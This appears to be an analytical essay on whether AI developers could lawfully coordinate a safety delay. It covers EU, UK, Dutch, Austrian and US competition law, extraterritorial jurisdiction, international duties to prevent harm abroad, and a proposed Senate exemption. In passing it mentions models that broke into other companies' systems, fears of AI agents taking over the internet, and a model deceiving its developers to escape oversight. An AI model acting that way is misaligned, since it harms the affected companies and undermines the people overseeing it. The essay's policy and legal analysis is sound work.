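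Ordinary chatbot subscribers are much harder to call polluters than drivers are, because asking a chatbot for twice as many recipes doesn't make a takeover of the internet any likelier, whereas driving twice as far causes about twice the emissions. The models that broke into other companies' systems in July weren't working for customers. The danger comes mostly from how developers train, test and secure their most capable models, and from a few malicious users.

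Subscribers contribute money, and developers train new models partly because they expect people to pay for them. But investors, governments and businesses that buy access in bulk also help pay for that training.

Whether the polluter-pays principle supports the delay depends on how much of the danger subscribers are responsible for. If they caused all of it, the principle would support the delay, which would cost them $600 million and prevent $1 billion of harm to residents. If they caused half, they would lose $600 million to prevent $500 million of harm that was their doing. The principle would support the delay only if they were responsible for at least 60% of the danger, or 15% if harm abroad also counted, and nobody has a good way to work out their share.

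The principle applies more naturally to the developers, who choose what to train and how carefully to test it. The delay leaves each subscriber $3 worse off, so a refund of $1 a month for three months would make up the loss and cost the developers $300 million in total. Subscribers would then no longer be subsidising anyone. Each developer would have to decide on its refund alone, because an agreement between competitors on refunds would come close to price fixing.

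### Whether legislation would be better

Even if subscribers ought to bear some of the cost, a legislature could impose it more fairly than competing developers could. A law binds every developer in the country, including those that would not have joined an agreement, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. Competitors who write their own restrictions may choose ones that suit them.

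In 2013 the Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), examined a plan by electricity producers to close five old coal-fired power plants. It estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers about €75 million a year, while cleaner air would be worth about €30 million. It assigned no value to the reduction in the plants' carbon dioxide emissions, because other companies could use the emission permits that the plants no longer needed. An AI developer outside a safety agreement could cause the same kind of leakage, offsetting the agreement's benefits. After the ACM objected to the producers' plan, the government closed the plants by regulation instead.

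Legislation can be slow. Amodei thought in September that agents capable of taking over the internet might be only 6 to 12 months away, and few legislatures could write, pass and begin to enforce a law on frontier training in that time. Developers could make an agreement that lasted only until a fixed date or until a law took effect. But a voluntary agreement could make the law seem unnecessary, and a developer that cooperated mainly to avoid clumsy regulation would want the agreement to seem sufficient.

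### Who may decide that buyers should lose

The dispute is over who may decide how much one group should lose for another's benefit. Few people would say that a resident who doesn't subscribe to an AI service matters less than one who does. The European Commission thinks competition authorities have no mandate to make this decision, and the CMA normally agrees. The CMA's *Draft Sustainability Guidance* (February 2023) defends the ordinary rule as a way to avoid trading competition off against other public goals and leaving groups of consumers worse off. The UK Supreme Court held in *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* (2020) that benefits to cardholders couldn't make up for harm to retailers.

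But an authority that counts only buyers' gains is also making a choice, since it gives everyone else's gains a weight of zero. *Competition law and sustainability*, by the law firm Hausfeld, cites a review of European decisions, judgments and speeches that found no predominant goal for competition law. This finding weakens the claim that the law has always been for buyers alone, but it gives officials no way to choose between goals.

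A more convincing argument is that a legislature can choose the goal and leave the competition authority to apply it. The UK has a legal duty to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. If the CMA approves an agreement because it helps meet that target, the CMA is relying on a choice elected politicians have already made.

Treating everyone equally also means counting losses outside the market as well as gains, which supporters of a delay may not like. A patient who has never used a chatbot might wait longer for a medicine that researchers would have found with the new model. In the example, residents gain $400 million overall, but a loss of about $1.70 to each of the 233 million who don't subscribe would cancel that gain.

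### Whether authorities can estimate the benefit

Competition authorities have some experience of putting a price on things that nobody sells separately. The best-known case is the "Chicken of Tomorrow", a 2013 plan by Dutch poultry producers and supermarkets to replace ordinary chicken with meat from birds kept in somewhat better conditions. The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, commissioned a survey in which people chose between chicken products with different prices, welfare standards and environmental effects. Their choices showed how much they would pay for each improvement.

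*Valuing sustainability* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2015) reports that consumers would pay 82 cents more per kilo for the plan's benefits, mostly for animal welfare. The extra cost was €1.46 per kilo, so they would have been 64 cents per kilo worse off. The ACM refused to exempt the plan. In *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, it found that people would pay for better animal welfare and a better environment, but not for these particular measures.

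The calculation counted the chickens' welfare only as far as shoppers would pay for it. It is also unclear how well surveys of what people would pay reflect what they care about, rather than what they can afford. The consumer organisation Which? warned the CMA that benefits measured this way may look larger for people with higher incomes.

After the refusal, competing companies started their own welfare schemes. The ACM's follow-up study in 2020 found that virtually all the varieties of chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan would have required (ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*). This is good evidence that companies can improve without an agreement, but it may not apply to AI, because subscribers can't easily tell which developer has the safest model, whereas shoppers can read a welfare label.

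Companies that want to weaken competition have a reason to exaggerate the benefits to society. In her January 2023 speech *Sustainability*, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, warned that the authority wouldn't tolerate spurious environmental claims as cover for anti-competitive practices. An authority can make exaggeration harder by putting the burden of proof on the companies and using official figures rather than theirs. For example, the British government publishes a value for a tonne of carbon dioxide, so companies mainly have to show how many tonnes they will save.

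AI developers would have much more room to exaggerate. They have the best evidence about their own models, and some would save money by racing less. In the delay example, every extra tenth of a percentage point by which they claim to reduce the chance of disaster adds $100 million to the estimated benefit to residents. A national AI institute could make the estimate instead, which would remove the conflict of interest, but the estimate would still be uncertain.

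### The Dutch and Austrian rules

After the chicken case, the ACM became more willing to count wider benefits. In draft guidelines from July 2020, it proposed counting benefits to society as a whole when an agreement reduced environmental damage and helped meet an official environmental target. Buyers wouldn't need full compensation, because their purchases contributed to the damage and they shared in the benefits. Animal welfare stayed under the ordinary rule, so a second chicken plan would still have had to leave shoppers no worse off. An AI safety agreement would probably have fallen under the ordinary rule too.

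The ACM partly retreated in 2023. Rosenboom and colleagues report that it said it would align with the European Commission, which had just published its Horizontal Guidelines. The ACM's October 2023 policy rule is still a little more lenient than the Commission's approach. The ACM won't look further into an agreement against environmental damage if the agreement seems necessary, its benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm, and buyers get an appreciable part of those benefits. It applied the rule to a joint purchasing initiative in January 2026, according to Ashurst's *Environmental Joint Purchasing* (2026). A similar rule for AI might well allow the three-month delay, since subscribers receive 30% of the residents' benefit.

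Austria went further by changing its statute. Since September 2021, its Cartel Act has deemed consumers to receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. Companies don't have to show that buyers benefit overall, though they must still meet the other conditions for an exemption. Because parliament made this choice, the Austrian competition authority doesn't exceed its mandate by applying the rule. But the rule covers only ecological benefits. EU law also prevails when an agreement may affect trade between member states, as one between frontier developers almost certainly would.

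Belgium has recently taken a more lenient approach within the EU framework. Its guidelines recognise collective benefits to a wider group than buyers, according to Mondaq's *New Belgian Antitrust Guidelines On Sustainability Agreements*.

### Britain's exception for climate agreements

The CMA published its final Green Agreements Guidance on 12 October 2023. UK law has the same four conditions for an exemption as EU law. For most environmental agreements, the CMA counts only benefits to buyers, but for agreements that combat climate change, it counts benefits to all UK consumers, effectively everyone in the country. *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (Dolmans, Holland and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to the Dutch draft. The companies must show that the benefits match or exceed legal requirements or well-established targets, such as the Paris Agreement's. Cardell added that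 buyers must be among the people who benefit.

Rosenboom and colleagues invented an example in which this rule changes the result. Three grocery delivery companies, which serve 15% of households, agree to replace their older petrol and diesel vans. Their prices rise by 1% for a year, which costs customers £152.3 million. Over five years, the new vans save 762,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth £202.2 million at the government's central values. The customers' 15% share of that benefit is £30.3 million.

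| | Benefit that counts | Cost to customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | £30.3 million | £152.3 million | Fails |
| CMA | £202.2 million | £152.3 million | Passes |

The result in Britain depends on the value of a tonne. If each tonne were worth half as much, the benefit would be £101.1 million and the agreement would fail there too.

The CMA applied the wider test to a real proposal in March 2024. The conservation charity WWF-UK wanted competing supermarkets to require net-zero targets from suppliers responsible for at least 80% of each supermarket's supply-chain emissions, up from 50%. The CMA (2024) put the benefit at between £1.1 billion and £3.3 billion in 2030, depending on the value placed on a tonne of emissions, and said the true figure was likely to be lower. It didn't expect to take action against the proposal. This was an easy case, because the CMA thought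 the risk of significant harm to competition was low in any event.

The calculation is also more generous than it looks. Officially only benefits to UK consumers count, but the CMA used the full value of every tonne of avoided emissions without subtracting the benefit to people abroad. Rosenboom and colleagues explain that the government derives the official values from the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet its targets, so they don't measure damage to Britain anyway.

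Companies still have to show that they need to cooperate. In January 2026 the CMA stopped short of endorsing a scheme in which food producers, insurers and others would jointly pay farmers to restore land. The organisers argued that the scheme didn't affect how the companies compete and that none of them could do the work alone. Mondaq's *Narrowing The LENs* reports that the CMA rejected both arguments, because companies increasingly compete on their environmental records and some might be able to fund certain projects alone. AI developers who said they couldn't make their models safer separately would also face questions about whether they compete on safety and whether any of them could do some of the work alone.

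### Why climate was singled out

The CMA gave four main reasons for treating climate change differently: the size of the threat, the degree of public concern, the government's binding commitments, and the prospect of devastating and lasting effects once the climate passes certain tipping points. It did not extend this treatment to biodiversity agreements, though it called them critically important. According to Dolmans and colleagues, the CMA has said it will keep that decision under review.

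Several organisations disagreed with where the CMA drew the line. Frontier Economics, an economics consultancy, recommended in its *Submission on CMA draft guidelines on sustainability agreements* (2023) that the wider test also apply to other environmental agreements, such as those that reduce biodiversity loss. In a joint response, the environmental law charity ClientEarth and the competition lawyer Simon Holmes called biodiversity loss an existential threat comparable to climate change. If the size of a threat were enough to justify the wider test, people who expect an AI catastrophe could argue for applying it to AI safety agreements.

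Some of the CMA's reasons carry over to AI. The kind of disaster Amodei fears would be enormous and might be irreversible. It would harm subscribers as well as everyone else. The CMA relies on a similar overlap to distinguish climate agreements from the Mastercard case, in which retailers and cardholders were essentially separate groups. There is also political concern about AI, as the September call by the leaders of 21 countries showed.

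Of the reasons for counting benefits to people outside the market, the government's binding commitments fit AI worst. Britain has a legal target for greenhouse gases, but none for the chance of an AI disaster or for how fast models may improve. An official who approved a coordinated delay would therefore have to choose the goal as well as judge whether the agreement served it. AI safety also has no unit like the tonne of greenhouse gas, which the government has already valued, and no measure like the litres of fuel a company saves.

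Climate seems to get special treatment more because of these practical advantages than because other threats are thought to matter less. The CMA could extend the wider test to AI without a new statute, since the exemption in the Competition Act isn't limited to the environment. The CMA would have a stronger mandate if Parliament first set a standard, such as a maximum level of risk for releasing a model. If a subscriber sued, a judge could still reject the CMA's reading of the Act.

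### The three-month delay under the wider test

If an authority counted all residents, the delay in the example would pass, because their $1 billion benefit exceeds the subscribers' $600 million loss. But that benefit depends on the assumed fall of one percentage point in the chance of disaster. A disaster would cost the country $100 billion, so if q is the fall in probability, the delay passes when

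$100 billion × q ≥ $600 million,

that is, when q is at least 0.6 percentage points. If only subscribers' benefits counted, q would have to be at least 2 points. If everyone in the world counted, 0.15 points would be enough.

| Fall in the chance of disaster | Benefit to subscribers | Benefit to all residents | All residents' benefit minus the $600 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $600 million | $2 billion | $1.4 billion |
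| 1 percentage point | $300 million | $1 billion | $400 million |
| 0.6 percentage points | $180 million | $600 million | $0 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $30 million | $100 million | −$500 million |

If the delay lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it falls far short even on the wider test, which counts every resident. The wider test reduces the required fall in risk from 2 percentage points to 0.6, a factor of about 3.3. That helps only if the estimate of the fall is accurate to within a factor of about three, and estimates of AI risk differ by more than that. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with an excellent record gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. It is harder still to estimate how much a single repair would reduce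 the risk.

Experience won't settle the question either. Suppose the chance of disaster in a given period is 3% without the repair and 2% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need to observe about 3,800 periods with the repair and 3,800 without it. Laboratory tests can measure how often the flaw made a model misbehave, but someone still has to judge how often that misbehaviour would have led to a disaster.

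An authority could allow for its uncertainty by averaging the possible falls. If it thought a fall of one point and a fall of a tenth of a point equally likely, the average would be 0.55 points and the delay would narrowly fail. If it gave the larger fall a 56% chance, the delay would pass. No official could defend choosing 56% over 50%, or the reverse, on the existing evidence, yet that choice would decide whether 100 million people had to wait for a better model.

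The length of the delay is easier to control. Each month of delay costs subscribers $200 million, so if the repair lowers the risk by one point, residents break even on a five-month delay. If it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, they break even at half a month, provided the developers can finish the repair in that time.

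## Agreements whose effects cross borders

Even a delay of the right length may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Frontier developers sell the same models almost everywhere, so an agreement made in California changes what people can buy in France and Nigeria.

Many countries apply their own competition law to agreements made abroad that affect their markets, instead of leaving such promises to the authorities where the companies made them. They do so because a strong producer lobby may influence those authorities, while foreign customers have no voice there, as *Extraterritoriality under competition law*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, points out.

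### American law and foreign subscribers

Suppose the four developers agree in California on a three-month delay for models they sell worldwide. American subscribers can sue regardless of where the companies met, because sales to them are trade within the United States. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 determines whether a subscriber in Ecuador can also sue in an American court.

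The Act first removes from the Sherman Act all conduct involving trade with foreign nations, except imports. It then brings the conduct back if two conditions hold:

- The conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on trade within the United States, on imports or on an American exporter.
- That effect gives rise to a claim under the Sherman Act.

The leading case on the second condition is the US Supreme Court's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama sued them in Washington. The cartel had also raised American prices, so an American buyer had a good claim. The Court held that the foreign distributors did not have one, because their loss was independent of the effect in the United States. Justice Breyer asked why American law should replace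 Canada's, Britain's or Japan's decision about how to protect its customers. Germany, Canada and Japan had all filed briefs against letting the distributors sue, partly because the threat of triple damages might discourage cartel members from confessing to their own authorities.

An Ecuadorian subscriber would probably lose for the same reason. She has to wait because the release is late in Ecuador, and an on-time release in Ohio would not help her. She could argue that the losses in the two countries are linked because the model has a single worldwide release date. The vitamin distributors made a similar argument when their case went back to the appeals court, saying that the cartel could keep foreign prices high only by keeping American prices high too. The court rejected this in 2005 because the effect in America had to be the proximate (roughly, the direct) cause of the foreign loss,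 not just a necessary condition for it.

The Ecuadorian subscriber's case isn't helped by the developers having met in California. The US Department of Justice applies the 1982 Act regardless of where the conduct takes place, according to guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission in 2017. The department could still ask a court to end the agreement, because harm to Americans is enough for a government case. If the developers had a single release date for all countries, a court order ending the agreement would in practice help the subscriber too.

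Developers who delayed a model abroad but released it on time in the United States would face little risk under the Sherman Act unless the delay also had effects there. In an example from the guidelines, two foreign companies cut their sales of a mineral outside the United States, an American company exports more to fill the gap, and the price rises for Americans. Something similar could happen in AI if foreign developers held back their models and their customers moved to American ones, leaving less computing power for American subscribers.

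### When European law applies

European judges developed two tests for whether European law applies to agreements made abroad. The first comes from the European Court of Justice's *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), better known as Wood Pulp. The European Commission had fined pulp producers from Finland, the United States and Canada for coordinating their prices, and none of those who challenged the decision had its registered office in the European Community. The Court distinguished making an agreement from implementing it, and held that whether European law applies depends on where the agreement is implemented, because otherwise companies could escape the law by meeting somewhere else. The producers had implemented theirs in Europe by selling to European buyers at coordinated prices, whether or not they had branches there.

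This implementation test is hard to apply to an agreed delay, because developers implement a delay by not selling something. They could argue that a decision made in California to hold back a model is implemented there. A court might answer that they also implement it in Europe, by selling Europeans only the older models.

The second test, known as the qualified effects test, avoids this problem. European law applies under this test when conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. The EU's lower court used it in Gencor (1999), a case about a plan to combine two companies' platinum businesses in South Africa. The companies sold most of their metal outside western Europe, since the region accounted for about 20% of world demand. According to the judgment's text on Lexploria, the court held that effects elsewhere in the world couldn't stop the Commission from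 acting on a substantial effect in the EU's own market.

Competition Bulletin (2017) notes that the Court of Justice itself first recognised the test in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The Commission had found that Intel paid computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products containing chips from its rival, AMD. Intel objected that its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, concerned chips for delivery in China. The Court replied that probable effects were enough, and that the Commission could consider Intel's strategy as a whole instead of assessing each agreement separately.

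One part of the Intel case, about the postponed worldwide launch of certain computer models, closely resembles a coordinated delay in AI. Evidence of planned sales in a region made up of Europe, the Middle East and Africa was enough to establish at least potential effects in Europe. Developers that had planned to release a model in Europe would therefore find it hard to argue that the Commission lacked jurisdiction over the delay. A developer that had never planned to offer the model there would have a stronger argument.

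Britain has moved the same way. Its Competition Act used to cover only agreements that companies implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK. Parliament extended it in 2024 to agreements likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade there.

Other countries often bring their own competition cases after a European one. Hua and Belfield point out that South Korea ruled against Microsoft the year after the European Commission did, and that the Commission's investigations of Google led to others in Russia, Brazil, Turkey and South Korea.

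### Clean air for people outside Europe

An authority that can judge a worldwide agreement has to decide whether benefits to people abroad count. In the main example, those benefits are worth $3 billion, three times the benefit to residents of the first country. American courts hesitate to count benefits to buyers in another American market, so they are unlikely to count benefits to foreigners who buy nothing.

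In Europe, the question caused a dispute over the Commission's draft Horizontal Guidelines, published in March 2022. The draft already contained the fuel and cotton examples, under which cleaner air for European drivers could count but cleaner cotton fields abroad probably couldn't. Blockx (2022), in *Should European competition law only care about clean air for Europeans?*, called this "fundamentally iniquitous". If competitors agree to clean up their factories, the cleaner air can help to justify the agreement when the factories are in the EU, but not when they are in India, where the air may be dirtier and the government less likely to regulate it.

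Blockx's main objection is that the rule can require compensating the people who caused the harm. If Europeans demand T-shirts for €5 and cotton pickers suffer as a result, he finds it odd to insist on compensating the Europeans when the industry improves the pickers' conditions. He concedes that the Commission didn't invent the rule, since the treaty requires a fair share for consumers. But he thinks the law should either count both groups' health or leave both to legislators. Climate change might be an exception, because it affects everyone on Earth.

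The European Commission kept both examples, and the difference between them, in the final text of June 2023. A third example is more favourable to people abroad. Companies that sell 85% of the clothing in the EU agree to buy only from producers in developing countries that pay a minimum wage, and textile workers' wages rise by 20% on average. In the Commission's calculation for a cotton shirt, wages are about 30% of local production costs, so the factory price rises by at most 6%. Western companies then add 200–300% for transport, distribution and their own margin, so the shop price rises by at most 2%. Surveys show no clear increase in shop prices, so the agreement probably doesn't restrict competition appreciably, and nobody has to weigh the workers' gain against the buyers' loss.

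A safety measure that costs subscribers almost nothing, such as a common method for sealing test environments, could pass for the same reason, even if most of the people it protects live outside Europe. A three-month delay that costs each subscriber $6 fits this example less well.

An AI disaster would harm Europeans too, so their share of the benefit is easier to count than in the cotton example, but that doesn't make it easier to count the benefit to people elsewhere. Blockx's argument from responsibility is also weaker for AI, because ordinary subscribers do little to cause the danger.

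If an authority counted everyone, it would have to include losses abroad. The delay brings the world $4 billion and costs subscribers in the first country $600 million, which leaves $3.4 billion. If subscribers abroad also lost $6 each, it would take about 567 million of them to offset that. The delay would probably pass, but an official in Brussels would have to estimate how people use AI in Nigeria and Brazil, and would not answer to voters in either country. One advantage is that authorities in different countries would all be doing the same calculation.

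### One delay in two countries

Under current law, each authority makes its own assessment. Suppose the same delay also applies in a second country, where 20 million subscribers lose $120 million and residents as a whole gain $400 million. Subscribers are a fifth of the population, so they receive $80 million of that gain.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 100 million | 20 million |
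| Subscribers' loss | $600 million | $120 million |
| Subscribers' benefit | $300 million | $80 million |
| All residents' benefit | $1 billion | $400 million |
| If only subscribers count | Fails by $300 million | Fails by $40 million |
| If all residents count | Passes by $400 million | Passes by $280 million |

If the first country counts effects on all residents and the second counts only effects on subscribers, the delay is lawful only in the first. Yet the second country has the better bargain, because its residents gain more than three times what its subscribers lose.

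Developers with one release date for the whole world have to satisfy the strictest country. They could release the model in the second country without the delay, but then people elsewhere might get access to it through that country. People would also be using the model before the developers had repaired the flaw, so both countries could lose most of the benefit, much as they would if an outsider released a comparable model.

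A $2 refund to each subscriber in the second country, costing $40 million in total, would make up the shortfall, though each developer would have to decide on its refund independently. A shorter delay might also work. Each month of delay costs the second country's subscribers $40 million, so their $80 million benefit covers two months. In the first country, the subscribers' benefit covers only six weeks. A six-week delay would therefore just pass in both countries even if only subscribers counted, if the developers could finish the repair by then.

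More countries mean more chances to fail. If lawyers thought a delay had an 80% chance of being lawful in each of five places, and the five decisions were independent, the chance that it was lawful in all of them would be

0.8⁵ = 33%.

The real figure would be higher, because authorities would look at much the same evidence and often learn from each other. But a company's lawyers might still advise against an agreement, even if they expected to win in each country taken alone.

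### Exemptions, orders and comity

An antitrust exemption in one country doesn't bind authorities elsewhere. The American producers in Wood Pulp relied on the Webb-Pomerene Act, a US statute of 1918 that exempts export associations from American antitrust law. The European Court of Justice answered that the statute allowed them to form a cartel but didn't require it, so they could have obeyed both American and European law by competing. The US Department of Justice similarly warns that the certificates now protecting some export arrangements don't stop a foreign authority from investigating or taking action. If Congress exempted a coordinated delay, the European Commission could still fine the developers.

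American courts treat foreign permission the same way. In Hartford Fire (1993), American plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, of conspiring to restrict the cover available in the United States. The reinsurers asked for comity, meaning that a court holds back out of respect for another state. The US Supreme Court found no "true conflict" between American and British law, because the reinsurers didn't argue that British law required them to do what American law forbade. Four of the nine justices disagreed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. British approval of a climate-style exception for AI would therefore give developers little protection in California.

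Companies sued abroad over an agreement have a stronger defense if their government ordered it than if it only permitted it. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese exporters for fixing prices and restricting supply, and won a judgment of $148 million against the two that hadn't settled. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2021 because it read Chinese regulations as requiring the exporters to agree on prices and quantities, so they couldn't obey both countries' laws (Justia's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, 2021). The court gave the Chinese ministry's account careful consideration without treating it as conclusive. The decision was 2–1, and some evidence went against the exporters, because China had told the World Trade Organization that it no longer administered vitamin C exports (Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims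 Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies*).

The exporters didn't have to show that China would have punished them for disobeying, according to Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021). A related defence, foreign state compulsion, is stricter because it generally requires a risk of severe sanctions abroad and an honest effort to avoid the conflict. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* adds that no general rule of international law obliges a state to excuse anyone on this ground.

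European courts have not decided what they would do about a true conflict between European law and another country's law. In Wood Pulp, the Court of Justice found no contradiction between the two, so it didn't decide whether a contradiction would have required it to refrain from applying European law. The lower court left the question open again in Gencor, because the South African authorities had said only that the deal raised no competition concerns for them. The Commission's guidelines protect companies that public authorities compel to make an agreement, but the cases cited in support involve EU member states.

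Most government orders to slow down wouldn't conflict with European law. If the American government ordered each developer to wait three months, each would obey separately, and there might be no agreement for European law to forbid. An order would create a conflict if it required developers to agree on the dates among themselves, as China required its exporters to agree on prices.

Comity can also influence whether the authorities bring a case. The US Department of Justice considers whether a foreign government encourages the conduct and whether foreign enforcement could achieve the same result. If the British or Japanese government publicly supported a delay, an American prosecution might therefore be less likely. But subscribers who sue for damages don't need the department's permission, and the Court of Justice dismissed the comity argument in one sentence in Wood Pulp.

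### A state's duty to prevent harm abroad

Competition law can stop developers from making an agreement, but it doesn't oblige anyone to protect a hospital in Brazil from an American model. International law does place a duty of that kind on states. The best-known source of this duty is an arbitration between Canada and the United States over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation even though a private company owned the smelter, and the tribunal set rules for running it.

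In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote a more general version in its articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad from activities on its territory, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and also a low probability of disastrous harm, which suits the kind of event Amodei fears. They also ask the state to:

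- require its permission before a hazardous activity begins
- assess the risk to other countries
- notify the countries that may suffer and consult them
- inform the people likely to suffer, and find out what they think.

A state can do all this and still have an accident, because the duty is due diligence, meaning reasonable care given the danger. The articles aren't a treaty, though parts of them reflect rules that courts treat as binding on all states.

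The articles were written with factories, dams and reactors in mind, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". Harm from a pathogen made with a model's help would probably qualify. Coverage is less certain for a cyberattack that deletes patients' records, because only data crosses the border. Proof could also be harder than in the Trail case, where the tribunal had sulphur dioxide measurements and damaged trees to examine. Brazil would have to show a risk from a model that its experts may never have examined.

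Scholars disagree about how far the duty covers digital harm. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), by Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias, argues that states already have a patchwork of duties to prevent harm through information technology, including the duty not to allow significant harm across borders. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to international law on cyber operations, takes a narrower view. It says a state must act against a harmful operation from its territory once the state knows about it, but it rejects a general duty to take precautions. The difference matters for AI because a government that waits until AI agents have taken over part of the internet may be too late to stop them.

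In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson addressed AI directly, along with bioengineering and nanotechnology, and called for a new treaty with a body of experts, laboratory safeguards and a role for the public. A treaty seems safer than relying on the existing duty to prevent cross-border harm. That duty gives a government a reason to regulate its developers, but it sets no limit on a model's capabilities and no waiting period.

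The duty binds states because states make international law mainly for each other. A developer has to follow it only if its own country has made it domestic law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state can be responsible for climate damage if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions. The same reasoning might apply to a government that fails to regulate its AI developers, though the opinion was about the climate and advisory opinions aren't binding. Brazil couldn't easily bring this argument against the United States at the Court, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The hospital couldn't bring a case there because only states can.

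Developers might use the duty in their defence. In Empagran the Supreme Court repeated an old rule that judges should avoid reading an act of Congress in a way that violates international law. Developers could argue that a court that banned their delay would make the United States breach its duty to other countries. The argument is weak because a state can choose how to prevent the harm. The United States could forbid private agreements and order every developer to wait instead.

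### A say for people abroad

The main intergovernmental step so far came in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report yearly on AI's risks and benefits. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every member state can speak and companies, researchers and civil society can take part. The resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

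These bodies give countries without a frontier developer somewhere to raise their concerns, which neither the September talks between developers nor the American accord did. But the Panel's reports can't prescribe policy, and the Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body can delay a model, approve an agreement or order compensation. In September, 21 national leaders called for an international oversight body, which might have stronger powers but doesn't yet exist.

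## Proposed antitrust exemptions for AI safety cooperation

Congress, unlike the UN's new bodies, can make an agreement between AI developers lawful, at least under American law. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), would allow developers to cooperate by exchanging information about serious AI risks and by delaying or limiting AI to reduce those risks. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Congress hasn't passed it.

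### The six covered risks

The exemption applies only to cooperation against certain risks from AI:

- theft, copying, development or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an organisation one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant effect on security or public health
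- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system, for instance because it deceives them
- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- weak security that creates such a risk, or that lets one of the four countries benefit from unauthorised access

S. 5105 is mainly about protecting people who aren't AI developers' customers, since they would be most of the victims of the harms it lists. The list leaves out ordinary product defects, so developers couldn't use the exemption for an agreement about models that give subscribers bad tax advice. In antitrust cases, American courts have mostly counted benefits to buyers.

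It is less clear how far people abroad count. The risk categories for hostile countries and infrastructure refer to national security and national public health, presumably those of the United States. But the categories for weapons and loss of control have no geographical limit, so a delay to stop a model from helping to make a pathogen could qualify even if the most likely victims lived in Brazil.

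An antitrust exemption that includes the risk of losing control of an AI system would also cover a warning that a model has begun to deceive its developers, which the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not cover.

### What developers could do together

Under the exemption for exchanging information, companies could also give each other "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. The exemption isn't limited to developers, so a developer could warn a hospital about a dangerous model or lend engineers to a small water company, though it wouldn't have to do either. The recipient must use the help for security and have reasonable controls against other uses.

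The exemption for delay covers agreements to postpone or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Before starting, participants must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require participants to report whether it worked.

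The bill lists conduct that stays illegal, including price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts, and exchanging price or cost information, but the list qualifies only the exemption for exchanging information. Developers who fixed their subscription prices would still break the law, because fixing prices isn't a way of limiting AI. But a boycott or a division of the market can be. If four developers agreed not to supply a biology model to small drug companies, they would be boycotting those companies and also limiting deployment. If they agreed that only one of them would train models for hacking, they would be dividing a market and also limiting training. Both agreements could be sensible precautions, and both could be exempt.

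The wording also isn't limited to the participants' own models. Read literally, it could cover an agreement between developers and cloud companies to refuse computing power to an outsider. The European Commission treats direct pressure on outsiders as one of the most serious kinds of restriction. An American court might reject the literal reading, since courts generally interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the list to both exemptions. The announcement *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting boycotts and market allocation, but that prohibition applies only to the exemption for exchanging information.

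### Exclusive purpose and the burden of proof

Both exemptions require that an action have the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the covered risks. The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action is for other purposes.

This definition works fairly well for a bundle of documents, because a judge can see whether half the pages are about pricing. It is harder to apply to a delay, a single act that may have several motives. Developers that wait three months may save a lot of money on training. A judge could treat the saving as a side effect if they would have waited even without it, but the exemption may fail if an internal email describes the delay as a welcome chance to cut costs before a share sale.

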